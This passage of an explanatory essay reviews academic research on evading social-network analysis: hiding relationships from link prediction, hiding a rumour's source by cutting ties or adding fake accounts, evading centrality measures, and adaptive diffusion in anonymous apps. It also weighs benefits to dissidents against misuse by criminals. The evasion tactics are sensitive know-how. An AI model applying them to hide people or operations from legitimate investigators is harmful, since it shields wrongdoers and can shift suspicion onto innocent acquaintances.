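But eight hashtags are a small sample, and all came from one experiment. The researchers had 39 accounts for promoting them, so some hashtags may have had several starting points, whereas the algorithms look for only one. The researchers also changed only the recorded network, after the hashtags had spread, so the test doesn't show whether real users would have accepted the confederates or whether anyone would have noticed the missing edges.

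## Would these tactics work against a better-informed analyst, and whom do they help?

The tactics in both studies suit someone hiding from an outside analyst who has only a single, recent copy of the network. An analyst who also has older copies, dates or personal details could undo much of the hiding. Later research has begun to study analysts who expect evasion, but mostly for other kinds of network analysis.

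### Old copies of the network

In both studies, the seeker sees one snapshot of the network, which the evader has already edited. A platform keeps logs, however, so its staff can look up ties that a user has deleted. In 2019, Waniek and colleagues acknowledged that a seeker with a history of the network could restore its original structure. They answered that an evader can avoid creating a tie in the first place, for example by not making a phone call.

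This works only for someone who plans ahead. A person who decides to hide a relationship after years on a platform already has the mutual friends that suggest it. The source of a rumour can't retroactively avoid the contacts who spread it, and if she had avoided them, the rumour would have had fewer ways to spread.

Deleting ties can even help a seeker who has copies from before and after. In the earlier example, w hid her relationship with x by dropping A and B, the two friends they shared. A seeker who compares the copies can see that w dropped both and can look for people who know them both. If few people besides x do, the deletions point to the relationship w wanted to hide.

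In 2022, Waniek and colleagues replied that a source who can't hide from a platform's administrators may still hide from observers who see only public information. That argument is reasonable for most employers, journalists or acquaintances. But an outsider who saved the public network before the edits has much the same advantage as the platform.

### Dates, other evidence and missing edges

In much of the research on reconstructing a spread, the analyst has information that the seeker in the 2022 study lacks, such as when the spread reached each node, or at least in what order. If the times are complete and accurate, finding the source is trivial because the source has the earliest one.

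In their Twitter test, Waniek and colleagues used dates to identify the true source of each hashtag, which they took to be the first account to tweet it. Tweets carry public dates, so an observer who collected them could have found these sources without a detection algorithm. The test shows that the tactics can mislead algorithms that ignore dates, but not that they can hide a source from someone who checks the dates.

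The algorithms in both studies use only the network's structure, and Waniek and colleagues suspect that real investigators would add information specific to the case. If an employee leaks a document, for instance, a list of who had access may narrow the search more than any ranking of accounts. But someone who posts from an account nobody can trace to her has some protection even if the algorithm identifies the right account.

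The main simulations make the seeker too strong in one respect, because they reveal every edge that the evader hasn't removed. Waniek and colleagues also tested seekers who knew only a random share of the edges. As that share fell, hiding became significantly more effective in the vast majority of cases. Real gaps are not random, though. For example, an outsider who collects public profiles misses everyone with a private profile. The simulations don't show whether such gaps would help an evader as much.

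### A seeker who expects evasion

In its work on leaders, Rahwan's group first studied how to hide from an unsuspecting seeker. *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) describes those early models as not fully strategic, because the seeker does not respond to the evader's plan. *Strategic Evasion of Centrality Measures* (Waniek, Woźnica et al., 2021) addressed this by modeling the evader and the seeker as players in a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds.

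The seeker moves first and chooses degree, closeness, betweenness or eigenvector centrality as the measure for finding the leader. The seeker can also choose at random, with set odds for each measure. The evader knows these odds but not which measure will be chosen. She then cuts some of her own ties or introduces some of her friends to each other, aiming to rank lower while keeping her influence. The seeker knows how common different kinds of evader are, from those who care most about hiding to those who care most about influence, but not which kind this one is.

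In one version of the game, the seeker tries to minimise the evader's total payoff, including her influence. The seeker's choice of measure hardly mattered, since the best one beat the others by less than 1 percent. The evader's choice of edits changed her payoff by more than 100 percent.

The choice of centrality measure mattered more when the seeker cared only about finding the evader, who in this version used repeated rounds of Remove One, Add Many. In scale-free networks, the seeker's best strategy used degree 94 percent of the time on average, because the evader is almost certainly a hub and still has a very high degree after losing a few connections. In small-world networks, the best strategy used eigenvector centrality 94 percent of the time.

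*Hiding from Centrality Measures*, by Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues, extended this work in 2023. It found that an evader can usually predict whether a single edit will raise or lower her position, even without seeing the whole network. The study examined every plan of up to three or four edits in five real networks of 16 to 70 people. The evaders strongly preferred to remove edges, which agrees with the results on hidden relationships and sources. In artificial networks of 100,000 nodes, the evaders again used Remove One, Add Many, and most often chose the version with the fewest removals and the most introductions, which preserved more of their influence.

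Waniek and colleagues suggest extending the game to link prediction and source detection. The results so far don't show who would win, but the two games would probably differ. In link prediction, a seeker who chose unpredictably among the nine similarity indices would gain little against CTR, since cutting every shared contact brings the hidden pair's score to zero on all nine. In source detection, some rules that hide the evader from one algorithm expose her to another, so a seeker could run several algorithms and investigate anyone who ranks near the top of any list.

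A real seeker might also look for signs that the network had been edited, whereas the seeker in these games only chooses the best standard measure. Fifty new accounts that all connect to one another, as in the most effective confederate rule, would form a conspicuous cluster. A seeker who noticed the cluster could delete it and run the algorithm again.

### Predictors that use personal details

CTR works against a seeker who scores pairs by their shared contacts. Godziszewski, Vorobeychik and Michalak (*Adversarial Link Prediction in Spatial Networks*, 2023) considered a seeker who instead compares people's attributes, such as where they live or what they believe. Their model places each person at a point in a space whose dimensions are these attributes. People at closer points are more likely to know each other.

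The seeker first uses the visible edges to learn how the likelihood of a relationship falls as two people's attributes grow less similar, and can then score a pair from their attributes alone. Dropping mutual friends would not lower the pair's score unless the evader deleted enough edges to change what the seeker learned. To lower the score, the evader has to change her attributes, perhaps by editing the home town or interests on her profile.

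In the general problem, the evader can change the attributes of at most k people, moving each person's point by at most ε. She succeeds if the likelihood of every hidden relationship falls to a threshold θ or below. Godziszewski and colleagues prove that choosing whom to change is NP-hard even with two attributes. The proof uses vertex cover, as in the earlier work on deleting edges, because at least one person in every hidden pair has to move.

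Convex programming can solve the problem efficiently if the people whose attributes will change are fixed and the likelihood function is convex, which here means that it falls more and more slowly with distance. With yes-or-no attributes, hiding even one relationship is NP-hard, but for linear likelihood functions a fast method finds a solution whose total change is at most twice the minimum. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no test of CTR or OTC.

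A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that can combine people's attributes with the structure of their network. It builds a numerical description of each node and repeatedly updates it with information from the node's neighbours, so its predictions can depend on shared contacts, personal details and people several steps away.

Waniek and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack on models that learn from networks: poisoning, which corrupts the training data, and evasion, which changes the data given to a trained model. Cutting ties could do either, depending on when the model is trained. But the 2019 experiments used only similarity indices, the 2022 experiments used the seven algorithms described earlier, and neither 2023 paper tests CTR, OTC or the source-hiding rules against a graph neural network.

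The existing results may not hold against a seeker who uses a trained model. The proof that dropping a shared contact never raises a pair's score relies on the formulas of the nine indices, but a trained model can give any weight to any pattern. The seeker could even train the model on networks that evaders had edited, so that it learns to recognise the patterns CTR leaves.

### Hiding the source through how the message spreads

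Before the 2022 study, Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues (2014) had found a way to hide a source without editing the network. In *Spy vs. Spy*, they designed a protocol for anonymous messaging apps such as Secret, Whisper and Yik Yak. The protocol, called adaptive diffusion, hides the source by controlling how a message spreads.

Ordinary spreading reveals the source because the message moves outwards in every direction, leaving her near the middle. Suppose everyone has three contacts and the network has no loops. If the source sends a message to all three of her contacts, the seeker sees four people who have it and can identify the source as the one connected to the other three.

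Under adaptive diffusion, the source sends the message to just one randomly chosen contact. This contact, the "virtual source", passes it to his other two contacts. The seeker sees the same pattern of four people, but the virtual source is now in the middle, and the real source is equally likely to be any of the three people around him.

The virtual source next decides at random whether to keep his role:

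- If he keeps it, the three people around him each send the message to their two other contacts.
- If he gives it up, he hands it to one of his contacts, but never back to the person he got it from. The message then spreads only on the new virtual source's side, for two steps, until it has reached equally far in every direction from her.

Either way, ten people now have the message: the virtual source, its three neighbors and six people two steps away. The real source is one of the three if the first virtual source kept the role and one of the six if it passed the role on. For all nine to be equally likely sources, the first virtual source must keep the role with probability 3/9, or one third. The process then repeats, with a probability that depends on the time and on how far the role has moved from the real source.

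Fanti and colleagues prove that, in an infinite network of this regular kind, once n people have the message, even the best possible guess finds the source with a probability of only about 1/n. The message takes at most twice as long to reach n people as it would by the fastest method. Real social networks are irregular and contain loops, but in simulations on a sample of Facebook the protocol hid the source nearly as well as any method could.

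This guarantee is much stronger than success against seven standard algorithms, because it holds even against a seeker who knows how the protocol works and has unlimited computing power. But the seeker still has only one snapshot and no dates. *Hiding the Rumor Source* (Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues, 2015) also considers spies, users who report when and from whom they received a message. The instructions that coordinate the spread can reveal too much to spies, so the protocol needs a different version.

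An app's designer has to build adaptive diffusion into the app before anyone sends a message, and every user's app has to follow it, so a single user can't adopt it on an ordinary platform. She can edit her own contacts there, even after the message has stopped spreading, but this offers no guarantee comparable to adaptive diffusion's.

In the discussion section of their 2022 paper, Waniek and colleagues state that no existing work had considered strategically hiding the source of a diffusion from detection algorithms. But Fanti and colleagues had published adaptive diffusion, which does this, more than seven years earlier. In the abstract, Waniek and colleagues make the narrower claim that earlier research had ignored sources who rewire links or introduce fake nodes. Adaptive diffusion does not contradict this claim, since it leaves the network unchanged.

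### Who benefits and who may be harmed

In the 2019 article, Waniek and colleagues describe choosing which relationships to disclose as a basic right and offer their rules to the general public as a means of self-protection. In the 2023 study of centrality, Waniek and colleagues give equal attention to misuse, noting that an opposition blogger under an authoritarian government and the leader of a terrorist organisation may want the same kind of concealment. They hope their results will help persecuted groups protect their leaders and help law enforcement understand how criminals avoid detection.

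The benefit depends on what data the seeker can obtain. Fanti and colleagues warn that services that store authorship information on central servers are vulnerable to government subpoenas and hacking. The tactics may therefore give a dissident the least protection against her own government, the seeker she fears most, if it can demand a platform's logs. The same limit reduces the risk of misuse, since police who can lawfully obtain phone or platform records don't have to rely on what a suspect leaves visible. The tactics most clearly help ordinary users who want to hide a relationship from employers, marketers or strangers who can see only public friend lists.

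Removing edges and adding confederates also suit different evaders. One person can drop a few contacts alone and for free. Running 50 convincing fake accounts takes money and organisation, which a propaganda operation is more likely to have than a whistleblower.

Hiding a source can also put other people at risk. In the six-person rumour example, c moves to the top of the Degree ranking after v drops two friends, so a seeker who trusts the ranking will investigate c instead. That may not matter much if the rumour is harmless gossip, but under a repressive government, hiding the source could endanger an innocent acquaintance. The 2022 simulations measure the evader's position but not the risk to the people who take her place.

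### What should designers of detection tools look for?

In 2022, Waniek and colleagues called for tamper-proof source detection algorithms. These would help investigators trace disinformation, but they would expose whistleblowers just as effectively.

The 2022 paper gives conflicting advice on how to build new source detection algorithms. Its abstract recommends exposing concealed ties rather than fake nodes, which follows from the finding that removing edges is the stronger tactic. But in the discussion, Waniek and colleagues say that new algorithms need to identify "connections added since the start of the diffusion".

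A tool that looked only for added connections would miss the stronger tactic, removing them. In the rumour example, v removed two edges and added none, so the tool would find nothing to correct. It would detect confederates, whose edges are all new, but the same passage treats fake nodes as the smaller problem. It would also detect any friends the evader added herself, although these often make her more visible anyway.

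The advice in the abstract fits the evidence better but is harder to act on, because a removed edge leaves nothing in the network to inspect. Link prediction, which is designed to find missing edges, would do poorly in this example. After v drops a and b, she shares one contact with b and none with a. If the seeker ranks pairs by shared contacts, v and b tie for first with three pairs who really don't know each other, and v and a tie for last.

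Records that the evader can't edit are more promising. These could include older copies of the network, the dates of messages, or phone logs that the seeker can compare with friend lists. Waniek and colleagues say that future algorithms will need information on how both the spread and the network change over time. They also warn against trusting today's source detection algorithms without being sure that the source has not tried to hide. An investigator can rarely be sure of that, so a high ranking is better treated as a reason to look for other evidence than as proof.
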